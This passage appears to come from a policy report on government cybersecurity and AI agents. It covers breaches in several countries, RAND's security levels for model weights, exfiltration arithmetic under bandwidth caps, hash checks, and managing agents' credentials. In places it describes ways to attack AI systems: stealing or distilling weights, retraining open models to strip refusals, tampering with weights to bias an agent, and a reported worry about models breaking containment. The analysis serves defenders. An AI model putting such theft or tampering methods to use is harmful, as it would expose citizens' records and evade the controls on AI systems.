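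The government says it has contained the attack, but it can't get the documents back. In *Why some defence companies feel exposed after the AI Cyberattack on Canada* (Trinh, 2026), the chief executive of an AI company with military contracts says the system holds practically all of a defence firm's product line and customer list. An unnamed robotics executive suspected Russia, but that is a guess, and the defence minister declined to say where the attacks came from.

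### What auditors found in Britain and Canada

Audits strengthen the objection because they cover agencies that had no famous breach. *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, drew on independent reviews of 58 critical government IT systems. The reviewers found that several basic controls were poorly developed, including equipment lists, monitoring and plans for responding to attacks. Officials told ministers that the risk was extremely high.

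Before April 2023, British departments assessed their own cybersecurity, and the government used those assessments to estimate that a quarter of its organisations met the minimum standards. The reviewers also left out legacy systems (ageing technology still in use). In March 2024, departments reported at least 228 of these systems and rated 63 as red for the likelihood and impact of something going wrong. Departments had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of the 228. Many AI agents in government would have to work with such systems, since old databases often hold the records that a benefits or tax office needs.

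One in three cybersecurity roles in central government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker in 2023–24, and in several departments more than half of the security team posts were empty. Departments had received £1.3 billion for cybersecurity and old IT, but some later cut back their security programmes to pay for other things. Britain, another top-tier country in the ITU's index, therefore has agencies that resemble the invented benefits agency with its team of three.

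A year before the latest breach, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada reported in *Cyber Security of Government Networks and Systems* (2025) that the government had a "sound and comprehensive" strategy and good sensors, some of which the United Kingdom had adopted. But the government had no complete list of its own devices, and a project to build one, begun in 2017, was still unfinished. In June 2024 it had also paused a project to detect suspicious events and respond to them automatically.

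Many federal organisations did not use the central services. Rules required 85 organisations to connect through a secure internet service, but 22 did not. Another 119 could choose whether to use it, and 95 chose not to. Some of the organisations the auditors consulted worried about their independence or found that the services didn't fit their needs.

The foreign affairs department that lost the export documents had already suffered a month-long attack in January 2024. Agencies were slow to share information, which gave the attacker longer access to personal data. TechInformed reports a seven-day delay in one incident. It isn't clear whether any of the gaps the auditors described contributed to the 2026 breach.

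The strongest form of the objection is that it would be a double standard to tell Senegal or Morocco to keep agents away from sensitive work because of failures that the US, the UK and Canada share. States that top the rankings also miss patches, leave security posts empty, lose track of their devices and learn of intrusions from suppliers, yet nobody concludes that the US Treasury should give up digital payments. On this view, keeping agents away from sensitive work would also leave Senegalese and Moroccan citizens with slower services.

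Capacity can also fall. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US federal systems and critical infrastructure, has lost roughly a third of its staff since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. The president's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more posts, about another quarter of the staff. The acting director has since told employees that the agency plans to hire more than 300 people, and some experts doubt that it was very effective before the cuts. Still, an agency that approved an AI agent in 2024 on the assumption that CISA would help in an emergency should check that assumption again, and a national score from that year would not reflect the change.

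### Whether the difference lies in what happens after a breach

The cases give mixed support to the argument that, although all states suffer breaches, stronger ones notice them sooner, contain the damage and recover faster. Such a difference would matter a great deal for AI agents, because their risk depends heavily on how long a mistake or misuse can continue.

Breaches reveal little about how well governments detect intruders. Indonesia noticed its attacker after about two days and Costa Rica after about a week, while the attacker in Canada's foreign ministry in 2024 had a month. These times are misleading because ransomware gangs reveal themselves to get paid, while spies try to stay hidden. A government that has faced only ransomware gangs will therefore seem quick to detect intrusions. Canada has not published the date when the 2026 intruders first reached the export system, so outsiders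 cannot calculate how long detection took.

Morocco and Canada make a fairer comparison because both lost confidential records from a government database. Within six days of learning of the breach, Canada had published a count of the documents and said it had contacted everyone affected. Morocco's fund disputed the leaked files, and the people in them reportedly heard nothing official. An agency can tell which records an intruder opened only if it has logs that cover the system and staff who can read them, so Canada's quick count is decent evidence of a real difference in capacity.

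Canada also seems to have done better at containment. It took the armed forces' recruitment portal offline when staff saw suspicious activity, and the federal cyber centre later said no data had been lost there, according to The Canadian Press' *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks* (2026). Costa Rica, by contrast, suffered a second major attack while still recovering from the first. But the Canadian account is less than two weeks old and comes from the government, and early figures often grow, as Indonesia's did.

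Wealth does not appear to guarantee a quick recovery from a cyberattack. Costa Rica restored its tax portal about eight weeks after a ransomware attack. The British Library, which ransomware hit in October 2023, was still rebuilding its research services and IT systems a year later, and the National Audit Office found that under-investment in technology had made the attack worse. Canada's National Research Council needed years and an estimated $100 million to recover from a 2014 breach. These cases don't prove that Costa Rica recovers better, because a finance ministry gets priority over a library and rebuilding systems properly takes longer than switching old ones back on.

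Money allows a government to survive a slow recovery from a cyberattack. A rich state can usually pay for extra staff and replacement systems while services are disrupted, whereas Costa Rica turned to foreign donors and Indonesia got its decryption key from the attackers. Money also helps a state absorb the harm from an AI agent that goes wrong, but it does not help a person whose bank details are already on Telegram.

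The reply holds for containment and for knowing what an intruder took, but much less for detection and recovery speed. Even where it holds, it rests on a handful of cases that were not randomly chosen. The third step of the argument, that some states do not carry out routine security work reliably, is still supported, but it describes agencies better than states. Indonesia's immigration authority recovered in days although most of the country's data centre had no backup, and some British departments have half their security posts empty.

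The objection is also weaker than it seems. If the United States and Canada fail at the same routine security tasks as Senegal, one could conclude that Senegal may use AI agents in whatever ways they do. One could also conclude that all three governments should hold back from using agents in departments where those tasks go undone. Breaches in rich states support the second conclusion at least as well as the first.

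The table below leaves out weaknesses that would matter little to an agent. It also shows how well established each gap is, because several are based on inference.

| Case | Missing or weak safeguard | Basis | Why an AI agent depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica, 2022 | Multi-factor authentication or a similar control | Inferred from AdvIntel's account | Anyone holding the agent's credential can do what the agent can do |
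| Indonesia, 2024 | Compulsory backups; a prompt response when protection goes off | Officials confirmed the lack of backups; the slow response is an inference | Staff need a clean copy to undo an agent's wrong changes |
| Morocco, 2025 | An alarm for bulk copying of records | Inferred from the date on the archive | An agent reads records quickly, so theft through it can look like work |
| Senegal, 2026 | Prompt patching, with a working national team as backup | CybAfriqué; officials have not confirmed it | The agent's tools and servers run software that needs patches |
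| US Treasury, 2024 | Protection of a powerful key held by a supplier | US Treasury | Agents often rely on suppliers' services and keys |
| Canada, January 2024 | Fast sharing of information during an attack | Office of the Auditor General of Canada | Several agencies may have to stop a shared agent at once |
| Canada, November 2026 | Possibly patching | Officials applied patches but have not named the gap | The agent's tools and servers run software that needs patches |

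## Protecting model weights held by a government

Costa Rica restored its tax portal after its breach, but the Moroccan salaries posted on Telegram will stay public. The theft of secret model weights is just as permanent. Researchers have worked out in detail the security needed to prevent it, which is far more than most ministries have. Whether this gap matters depends on which weights, if any, a ministry holds.

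### Why nobody can recall a copy

An agency can cancel a stolen credential by changing a record on its own server so that it no longer works, but it cannot cancel stolen model weights. The weights are a file that the thief's computer can run without contacting the developer, so the copy will still work after the owner changes every password and shuts down the machine it came from. A court order can apply only to copies whose holders the owner can find.

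The thief also avoids most of the expense. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model costs less than half a US cent per 750 words, approximately. Besides computing power, the thief needs to know the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, and cites leaks from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

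Stealing a model does less harm once anyone can download a better one, so keeping weights secret for two years may be enough.

### How RAND classifies attacks and attackers

RAND wrote its report for companies that build frontier models (the most capable of their time), not for ministries. It interviewed 32 experts, although the report's conclusion gives the number as 31. They were 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six national security officials, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

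RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Fifteen are ordinary digital intrusion: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, and undermining or bypassing the access control system. Five are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The other 18 include eavesdropping, physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers, and bribing or threatening staff. RAND warns that strong protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly rates an agency by its weakest protection.

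RAND then defined five classes of attacker by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand the class with the same number. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Security staff | Longest wait for critical updates on production systems | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
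| SL1 | OC1: hobbyists and untargeted attacks | Can be one person | About a month | No number set |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate effort | Qualified team on call at all hours | 21 days | No number set |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | At least 24 people, or 5 per cent of all staff if that is more | 7 days | 2 |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups | About 100 people | 7 days | 4 |
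| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the strongest states | At least as many as SL4 | 7 days | 8 |

To decide which protections belong at which level, the team asked experts to rate how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A protection against a vector goes into the lowest level where the vector scores above 1 for the matching class of attacker. For example, if an attack scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, the protection against it first appears at SL3. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for OC4 or OC5, so an organisation that worries only about criminals can ignore them.

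Besides applying the rule, RAND adjusted the levels in repeated consultations with experts, partly to add redundancy. The scores are rough summaries of their opinions, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

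Each score also describes a single operation. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeded would be 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). A low score is therefore limited reassurance for a government that holds something many groups want.

### What SL2, SL3 and SL4 require

At SL2, an organisation keeps weights on servers, never on laptops. It encrypts them and stores the decryption keys in a dedicated system. Staff who work with the weights prove their identity with a hardware security key, and each interaction is recorded in a log that nobody can edit. The organisation also hires outsiders to try to break in. The whole development team may still have access. The hardest part for a small agency is probably staffing a team on call at all hours, although RAND allows a contractor to provide it. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND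 calls one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

At SL3, even trusted staff can no longer read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. They use software that security staff have checked, a channel that lets very little data out, or a network with no outside connections. RAND allows up to 100 people to run their own code through the narrow channel, 50 to work on the isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Two people have to approve any change to sensitive code. The machines that hold the weights are not used for anything less secure. The organisation checks the background of every employee and screens those with access to the weights again every six months. Under the 5 per cent rule, a ministry with 1,000 employees would need 50 security staff.

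Some experts wanted access cut to the low tens of people. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

At SL4, RAND does not rely on software for the most important protections. The weights sit in a physically separate setup, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Guards and electronic systems stop even two people together from entering without further approval, and phones and laptops stay outside. Changes to code that handles the weights take effect only after at least 24 hours, so that someone can block a malicious change. At least ten of the roughly 100 security staff have worked on state-level hacking, in attack or defence, and the team can overrule managers who want to launch a product quickly. RAND suspects that no standard cloud service could meet these conditions.

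SL5 adds complete isolation and very strict limits on suppliers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Whether governments reach even SL1

The feasibility scores are for attacks on an average technology company at SL1, with only widely available protections. Attacks on a government agency with weaker defences would be easier than the scores indicate.

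SL1's requirements are modest. They include a second proof of identity for every sensitive account (a code sent by text message is enough), updates within two weeks (a month for difficult systems), a log of who opened the weights, and a yearly internal review. Devices with sensitive access should have a modern design, for example from the past four years.

Even so, the public evidence doesn't show that any government meets SL1 throughout. Costa Rica's finance ministry probably didn't use multi-factor authentication on its remote-access service. British departments reported at least 228 legacy systems, which would presumably fail the test of modern design if they had access to anything sensitive. In Australia, only 34 per cent of federal bodies reached Level 2 for multi-factor authentication, but Level 2 is stricter than RAND's test at SL1, so some of the rest may well pass that test. Canada's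 government had no complete list of its own devices, which RAND expects at SL2.

If CybAfriqué is right that Senegal's identity authorities missed a patch before the breach, the delay was only four days, which RAND's seven-day deadline for production systems at SL3 would have allowed. Meeting a deadline doesn't help much if attackers move faster, which is one reason to have two layers of defence.

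These findings cover whole agencies, whereas RAND's levels apply to the system that holds the weights. A ministry with careless email habits could in principle still protect that system well. It could also keep the weights in a standard cloud provider's data centres, which RAND accepts as meeting the physical requirements of SL1 and SL2. But the ministry would still have to manage its own cloud accounts, and a stolen administrator credential could give an attacker direct access to the weights.

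### Intelligence services at home

Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government trying to copy the weights in secret. RAND warns that protecting weights is "significantly harder" in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations on their own soil. Such a service may not need to hack anything, because it can order a data centre to let it in or threaten an employee with jail.

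A ministry that holds model weights can rarely refuse its own country's intelligence service access to them, and it may see no reason to. A foreign developer that puts secret weights on the ministry's machines therefore has to consider both how well the state would guard them and what it might do with them. National cybersecurity scores don't help with the second question, because they measure defences against outsiders. A state with excellent security and an intrusive intelligence service could be a worse host than one with mediocre security and independent courts.

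### What has changed since 2024

In July 2026, RAND extended its framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels on top of the weight levels. Insights are harder to guard than weights because an employee can give one away in a short conversation, so the main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. According to the report, the two highest levels might also require isolated facilities and restrictions on staff travel, possibly with government support. Insight security matters to a government that wants to train its own model but hardly affects a ministry that runs a finished one.

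Others are working on Security Level 5 (SL5), the top level of protection for weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first version of a standard for data centres that could plausibly thwart the strongest states. An updated version contains 43 controls in 10 families and aims for that protection by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and workforce because these take years to plan. More than 50 participants are contributing, including AI companies, chip providers and data centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Nevo, who also worked on both RAND reports, proposes a national effort in the United States to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

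The leading developers are still well short of it. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The rating came from two people familiar with the matter, so outsiders can't check how the assessors reached it (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). It is consistent with Anthropic's own risk report in August, which acknowledged that the company's security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

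Both companies are trying to improve. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies are recruiting from the intelligence services, and that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA. RAND wants this kind of staff at SL4. Few governments could outbid these companies for such people, though governments with strong intelligence services wouldn't need to.

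A competitor can also get at a model's abilities without copying its weights, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (chunks of text) from American models in this way since at least late 2024. A government that protected a model's weights perfectly but let the public chat with the model would still have to watch for unusual volumes of questions.

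### How long a copy takes

RAND puts the size of a frontier model in the terabytes, which gives defenders an advantage. The time needed to copy a file over a network is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

One terabyte of model weights is 8 trillion bits, which take about 2.2 hours to copy at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second. If the agency caps outgoing traffic from the server at 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes about 9.3 days.

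Smaller files go much faster. The table assumes that a thief can use the whole connection.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| The same model, compressed to a quarter of its size | 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| A small model with 8 billion weights, at 2 bytes each | 16 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 3.6 hours |
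| A small add-on file made by fine-tuning | 200 megabytes | 2 seconds | 3 minutes |

Models often work decently when compressed to 4 bits per weight. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its file size.

The cap on outbound data doesn't stop the theft, but it gives the agency about nine days to notice a server sending data at the capped speed. That is enough time only if someone is monitoring the traffic. Indonesia's data centre noticed its intruder after about two days and Costa Rica's finance ministry after about a week, so either would have caught a copy of the full terabyte in progress, though Costa Rica would have had little time to spare. The attacker in Canada's foreign ministry had a month in 2024 and could have copied the terabyte three times even with the cap. Without the cap, all three governments would have been too late. The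 comparison makes Indonesia and Costa Rica look better at detecting intruders than they were, because their attackers wanted to be noticed.

The hypothetical benefits agency's three security staff work office hours, so nobody watches its systems for 64 hours every weekend. At 10 megabits per second, a thief could copy 288 gigabytes in that time. That is less than a third of the full one-terabyte model but more than the whole compressed version, so the thief could have a usable copy before staff return on Monday.

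The agency can work out a safer cap from its own schedule by deciding how much of the file it could afford to lose and dividing by the longest unwatched stretch:

cap = acceptable loss in bits ÷ seconds unwatched

To lose at most 1 per cent of the terabyte (10 gigabytes) over 64 hours, the agency needs to cap outgoing traffic at about 0.35 megabits per second. That leaves room for roughly 7,000 words of plain text a second, ignoring overheads, which could be enough for an agent that drafts letters and decisions but not for one that sends out scanned files or images.

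RAND's example at SL4 limits everything that leaves the protected setup to about 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a terabyte of weights, this is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second on average, so a full copy would take 20 years. The 10-megabit-per-second cap would allow nearly 800 times as much data out.

The experts disagreed about network caps. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that barely affects legitimate work, and others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Their effectiveness probably depends partly on who controls them. An intruder with administrator privileges can lift a limit set in software, and RAND requires hardware limits at SL4. Even a slow leak adds up if nobody checks the total traffic. A network cap also can't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so RAND adds guards, searches for unauthorised devices and bans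 on phones.

### Closed weights on government machines

A developer might agree to install a closed model in a ministry's own data centre, for instance if the ministry is not allowed to send its records abroad. RAND calls this on-premises deployment and lists it among the five settings in which weights need protection. A government's weak security matters most for weights in this setting, which is also hard to reconcile with RAND's higher security levels. At SL3, no third-party service may have access to the weights, and at SL4, no third party may enter the protected setup at all.

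Each additional copy of the weights is another target. RAND notes that comprehensive security elsewhere doesn't help if a less secure copy exists. If a developer at SL3 gives copies to ten ministries and only nine of them reach SL3, a thief will try to steal the tenth ministry's copy.

Governments also have weak incentives to protect the weights. If someone copies them from a ministry, the developer loses its investment and people everywhere face a capable model without the developer's restrictions, but the ministry's own service continues as usual. A finance official choosing between 24 security staff for the model and 24 inspectors for the tax office has an obvious reason to choose the inspectors. A developer could make the security staff a condition of the contract, but it would need a way to check that they were in place.

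Confidential computing may eventually ease this problem. It keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so a ministry could run a model without being able to read its weights. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly supported the idea. But in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production, and the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. That is a serious gap if the chips are in the ministry's own building and the developer does not fully trust the ministry.

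For now, a government with ordinary security can probably protect closed weights against opportunistic hackers if it spends enough. Defending them against criminal syndicates requires a larger security team than many agencies have, and even the leading developers are only at about that level of security. Such a government seems unlikely to be able to defend them against a determined foreign intelligence service soon, because money alone doesn't quickly produce the staff needed for SL4 or a physically separate data centre.

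### Published weights

RAND leaves open-weight models out of its analysis, and an agency that runs one can ignore nearly all the measures meant to keep weights secret. The agency doesn't need to cap outgoing traffic to protect the weights, although it may want to do so to protect its records.

An agency that holds model weights has to make sure that nobody changes them. Someone who alters or replaces the file could make an agent treat certain applications differently, and the change would be hard to detect because nobody can tell how a model will behave by looking at billions of numbers. The usual safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if even one number in the file does. The agency compares the hash of its copy with the publisher's, keeps a read-only master copy, and regularly compares the running copy with the master. RAND recommends the same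 kind of comparison at SL3 for software that protects the weights, and says organisations can extend it to the integrity of the whole system.

A server that reads one gigabyte a second can check the hash of a terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes, so even the agency with three security staff could run the check every night. But a successful check shows only that the file matches the listed hash. The release itself could be unsound, or someone could have changed both the file and its hash on the platform that distributes them. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on the alarm after an OpenAI hack into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish open weights. That incident isn't evidence that anyone altered a model, but it is a good reason to get the hash from somewhere other than the download page.

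The other concern is safeguards, since anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests. People publish altered versions under names similar to the original's, and a contractor in a hurry could install one. An agency should also not count on the model's refusals for its own protection, since an attacker can download the same model and test ways around them without leaving a trace in the agency's logs. Limits on what the agent can change or pay are safer because they work however the model behaves.

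A vendor that runs its own model can also notice suspicious requests and suspend an account, but an agency that runs an open model on its own machines has to detect misuse itself.

### Weights fine-tuned on citizens' data

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A benefits agency might fine-tune a model on past case files so that it learns how the agency's officials write decisions. This can make harmless, publicly available weights sensitive, because language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text and reproduce them. A model trained on files that contain names, illnesses and bank details may repeat some of those details.

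A model trained on government records can leak them in two ways. Someone can copy the weights and probe them at leisure, or an ordinary user can get the running service to reproduce a memorised passage. Guarding the weights prevents only the copying. If a citizen has the right to have a record deleted, the agency can delete it from a database in seconds, but it can't reliably find the record within the weights and may have to retrain the model.

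The protection that large file sizes give against theft largely disappears for fine-tuned models too. Fine-tuning often produces a small add-on file that works with the published model, and the add-on holds the private data. A thief could copy a 200-megabyte add-on in less than three minutes under the 10-megabit-per-second cap. RAND bases its caps on the assumption that frontier models are very large, and says the approach could become untenable if small models become dangerous. Agencies that keep private data in a small add-on already face a similar problem.

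The agency can avoid most of this by leaving citizens' data out of the training. It can fine-tune on invented case files, or leave the model as published and let the agent look up each record as needed. The records stay in a database with permissions and logs, where the agency can change, delete and restrict them as before. The model may write slightly worse decisions, and the agent's credential becomes more valuable to an attacker because it opens the database. But the agency can revoke a credential, so this seems a good trade.

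### Whether most states can ignore the problem

Most governments will probably never hold secret weights. In Rwanda and Ukraine, the vendor guards the weights, and the government instead takes on the risk of depending on that vendor. Other agencies can run open-weight models, whose weights are already public. RAND wrote for a few frontier companies, and its staffing levels would not make sense for a social security office.

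This objection is mostly right, because a state with weak security can use capable agents without holding model weights, and so avoid the hardest protection problem in AI. There is no public evidence that a government has lost secret frontier weights, though probably few governments have held any. The need to protect weights therefore does little to support the general claim that the weaker a state's security is, the less it can safely let agents do.

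Some governments will hold weights that need protecting. Some ministries, especially in defence, will want closed models on isolated machines. Some governments will train their own models and may want to keep them secret. A state can also host weights it doesn't own, if a developer builds a data centre on its territory. The developer then depends heavily on the local police and army to protect it from armed break-ins and military takeover, both of which are on RAND's list of attack vectors. Fine-tuning is probably the most common case, since an agency can create a sensitive model this way without anyone deciding that it should hold one.

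A government that isn't allowed to send its records to a foreign vendor and can't guard closed weights has to use an open model, which may be less capable than the best closed one. The difference may hardly matter for drafting letters or sorting complaints, but it might for detecting complex tax fraud, and the agency would have to decide whether the better model is worth the 24 security staff.

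## Controlling the credentials that AI agents use

Most governments will never hold secret model weights, but every agency that runs an AI agent has to look after the agent's credentials. An agency can cancel a stolen credential, unlike stolen weights, but only if someone knows the credential exists, learns that it has leaked, and has the authority to cancel it right then. This is ordinary account management, which even rich states do unevenly. In Australia, fewer than half of federal bodies reached the required level for limiting administrators' privileges.

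### What an agent holds

An agent usually has several credentials, and they differ in what a thief could do with them.

An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request to show that it may use a service. (An API, or application programming interface, is the part of a system that other programs connect to.) Anyone who has the key can use it, and many keys work until someone cancels them. An agency that calls a vendor's model over the internet normally has at least one key.

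A delegated token lets an agent act for a particular person, within stated limits and usually for a limited time. If a caseworker asks the agent to summarise a claim, the agent can get a token that gives it access only to what that caseworker may open.

A service account belongs to a program and has its own permissions, which cloud providers often bundle into "roles". The account stays active at night and on public holidays, and it remains active after the employee who created it has left.

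Single sign-on secrets are the worst to lose. Single sign-on lets people log in once, and a central service then confirms their identity to every other system by signing messages with a secret key. Anyone who copies that key can forge these messages and log in as any user. Attackers therefore look for sign-on secrets, as they did in an intrusion in Taiwan. An agent needs only a more limited secret that identifies it to the sign-on service, and it should not be able to read the signing key.

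### One token from issue to revocation

Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency, with its 2 million records and three security staff, wants its AI agent to read claimants' files. The agent needs a database token, and someone has to manage that token from the time it is issued until it expires or is revoked.

To issue the token, the agency needs an identity system (a directory of accounts that its other systems rely on), an administrator to run it, and a manager in the benefits department who is responsible for the agent. Without these, a developer will probably let the agent use their own account. The logs then record the agent's activity as the developer's, so the developer appears to read thousands of files a day. When the developer leaves, the agency either closes the account and breaks the agent, or leaves the account open for years to keep the agent running.

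Limiting the token means applying least privilege. The database administrator sets the limits, but only someone who knows the casework can say what the agent needs. The token might let the agent read records but not edit them, open only the claims assigned to it, and open at most 2,000 records in any 24 hours. If an old database offers only full access or none, the agency needs a gateway, a small program between the agent and the database that enforces the limits. If nobody does this work, the token will open all 2 million files, because granting full access is the quickest way to get an agent running.

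Least privilege is also harder to define for an agent than for older software, which does the same thing every time. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to define least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions the agent will need to take.

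The agency should store the token in a secrets manager, a system that keeps credentials encrypted and releases them only to approved programs. Without one, developers tend to paste credentials into code or settings files, and the credentials then spread to every copy of the code. Scanning software can check each code change for strings that look like keys, but someone has to respond to its alerts.

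When the agent uses the token, the database or gateway checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the request. It can also check that the request comes from the agent's own machine. Without these checks, someone who copied the token could use it from any computer, even after it should have expired. The agency needs an identity service that runs whenever the agent does, and someone to fix it when it fails.

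The agency also has to log which credential opened which file, store the log where the agent can't edit it, and have one of the three security staff review it. Without such a log, the agency would have to warn all 2 million claimants after a theft. Booth and colleagues ask how to make an agent's log tamper-proof and how to trace each action to the person who authorised it.

Rotation means replacing a credential on a schedule, so that any undetected copy stops working. In May 2025 the security news site KrebsOnSecurity reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had leaked a private key that could have let anyone query private xAI models for two months. The models appeared to be custom-made for internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter/X. Weekly rotation would have cut the two months to a week at most, unless the employee had published the new key too. To rotate safely, staff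 need a list of every program that uses the credential. Without one, each rotation may break something, and staff will put it off.

Revoking a credential means cancelling it at once, and a second xAI leak shows how easily people confuse this with deleting the published copy. In July 2025 an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) published a key that let anyone use more than four dozen xAI models. The employee had access to sensitive databases at the Social Security Administration and three government departments, according to KrebsOnSecurity. CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key* reports that the key appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 13 July and was removed after someone warned the employee by email. But security researchers found that the key still worked the next day because nobody had revoked it, so anyone who had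 copied it could keep using it.

That key gave access to xAI's models, not to government databases, so the leak did not in itself expose citizens' records. The case still matters to governments because the credential belonged to a supplier's service. Presumably only xAI could cancel the key, and a government security team could only have asked it to. An agency should therefore know in advance whom to call at each supplier, including at weekends. Revocation can also take effect late. Some systems accept a delegated token until it expires, without checking with the issuer whether it has been revoked, so an agency that relies on one-hour tokens may have to wait up to an hour for the last one to expire.

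### How much a stolen token exposes

The number of records a thief can read with a stolen token depends on how many records it reaches, how fast it reads, and how long it works:

records exposed = records per second × seconds until the token stops working

A thief can't read more records than the token can access. Suppose someone steals the benefits agent's token at 18:00 on Friday and reads 5 records a second until a security officer notices and revokes it at 08:00 on Monday. In those 62 hours, or 223,200 seconds, the thief reads 1,116,000 records, 56 per cent of the register.

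Suppose instead that the token has the cap of 2,000 records in any 24 hours, and the agency takes ten days to notice the theft. The thief gets at most 20,000 records, or 1 per cent. Although the agency takes nearly four times as long to notice as it did in the weekend theft, it loses about a fifty-sixth as many records. The thief would need 558 days to take as many as were stolen that weekend.

The table adds a token without a cap that expires an hour after the agency issues it.

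| Time until the agency revokes the token | No limits | At most 2,000 records in 24 hours | Expires after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| 62 hours | 1,116,000 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| 10 days | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 18,000 |

Without limits on credentials, safety depends on detecting thefts, which weak states are presumably bad at and which requires paying salaries every month. With a cap or a short expiry time, an agency that detects thefts badly still loses little. Setting a cap takes perhaps a few weeks of a database administrator's time and doesn't require overnight staff.

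The cap works only if the database or gateway enforces it, because a thief with the token can bypass the agent and any instruction to read no more than 2,000 records. Expiry is weaker than it looks in the table. It limits how long a copied token is useful, but someone who takes over the agent's machine can collect a new token every hour.

The 20,000 figure is probably too high if the agent keeps working while the thief reads records. Suppose the agent needs 1,500 records a day for its cases. The thief can then take only 500 a day, or 5,000 over ten days, before the agent hits the cap and claims start to pile up, which caseworkers would notice even if the security team didn't. A cap close to the normal workload is therefore a crude alarm as well as a limit, though the agency will sometimes have to raise it in a busy week.

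The number of records exposed is a poor measure of harm, though. A thief who can open only 2,000 files a day will pick the valuable ones, such as those of police officers or of people hiding from a violent partner. If the token opens only the claims assigned to the agent that day, the thief can't seek out those files. A token that can trigger payments also needs a dollar limit, since a single payment could do more damage than thousands of reads. If the agent can pay out at most 50,000 dollars a day without a human's approval, a theft that goes unnoticed for ten days costs at most 500,000 dollars.

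### Why agents make an old problem larger

Programs had keys and service accounts long before language models, and people were already storing these credentials insecurely. AI agents add to the problem in several ways.

One problem is the number of credentials. If the benefits agency grew to 40 agents, each using six services, it would have 240 credentials to manage. Replacing each by hand every three months, at half an hour a time, would take 480 hours a year, about a quarter of one person's working time. Replacing them weekly would take 6,240 hours a year, more than the whole three-person team works. So the agency needs software that issues short-lived tokens automatically.

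Agents also tend to get broader access than older programs, because broad access makes them useful and their designers can't list every step in advance. Permissions that are harmless separately can together expose sensitive information. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine the sensitivity of data once an agent has combined it, and whether the user may see the result. For example, a caseworker might be entitled to see a claimant's address in one system and the dates of their hospital appointments in another, but an agent that combined such records could list when particular homes are empty, which nobody meant to disclose.

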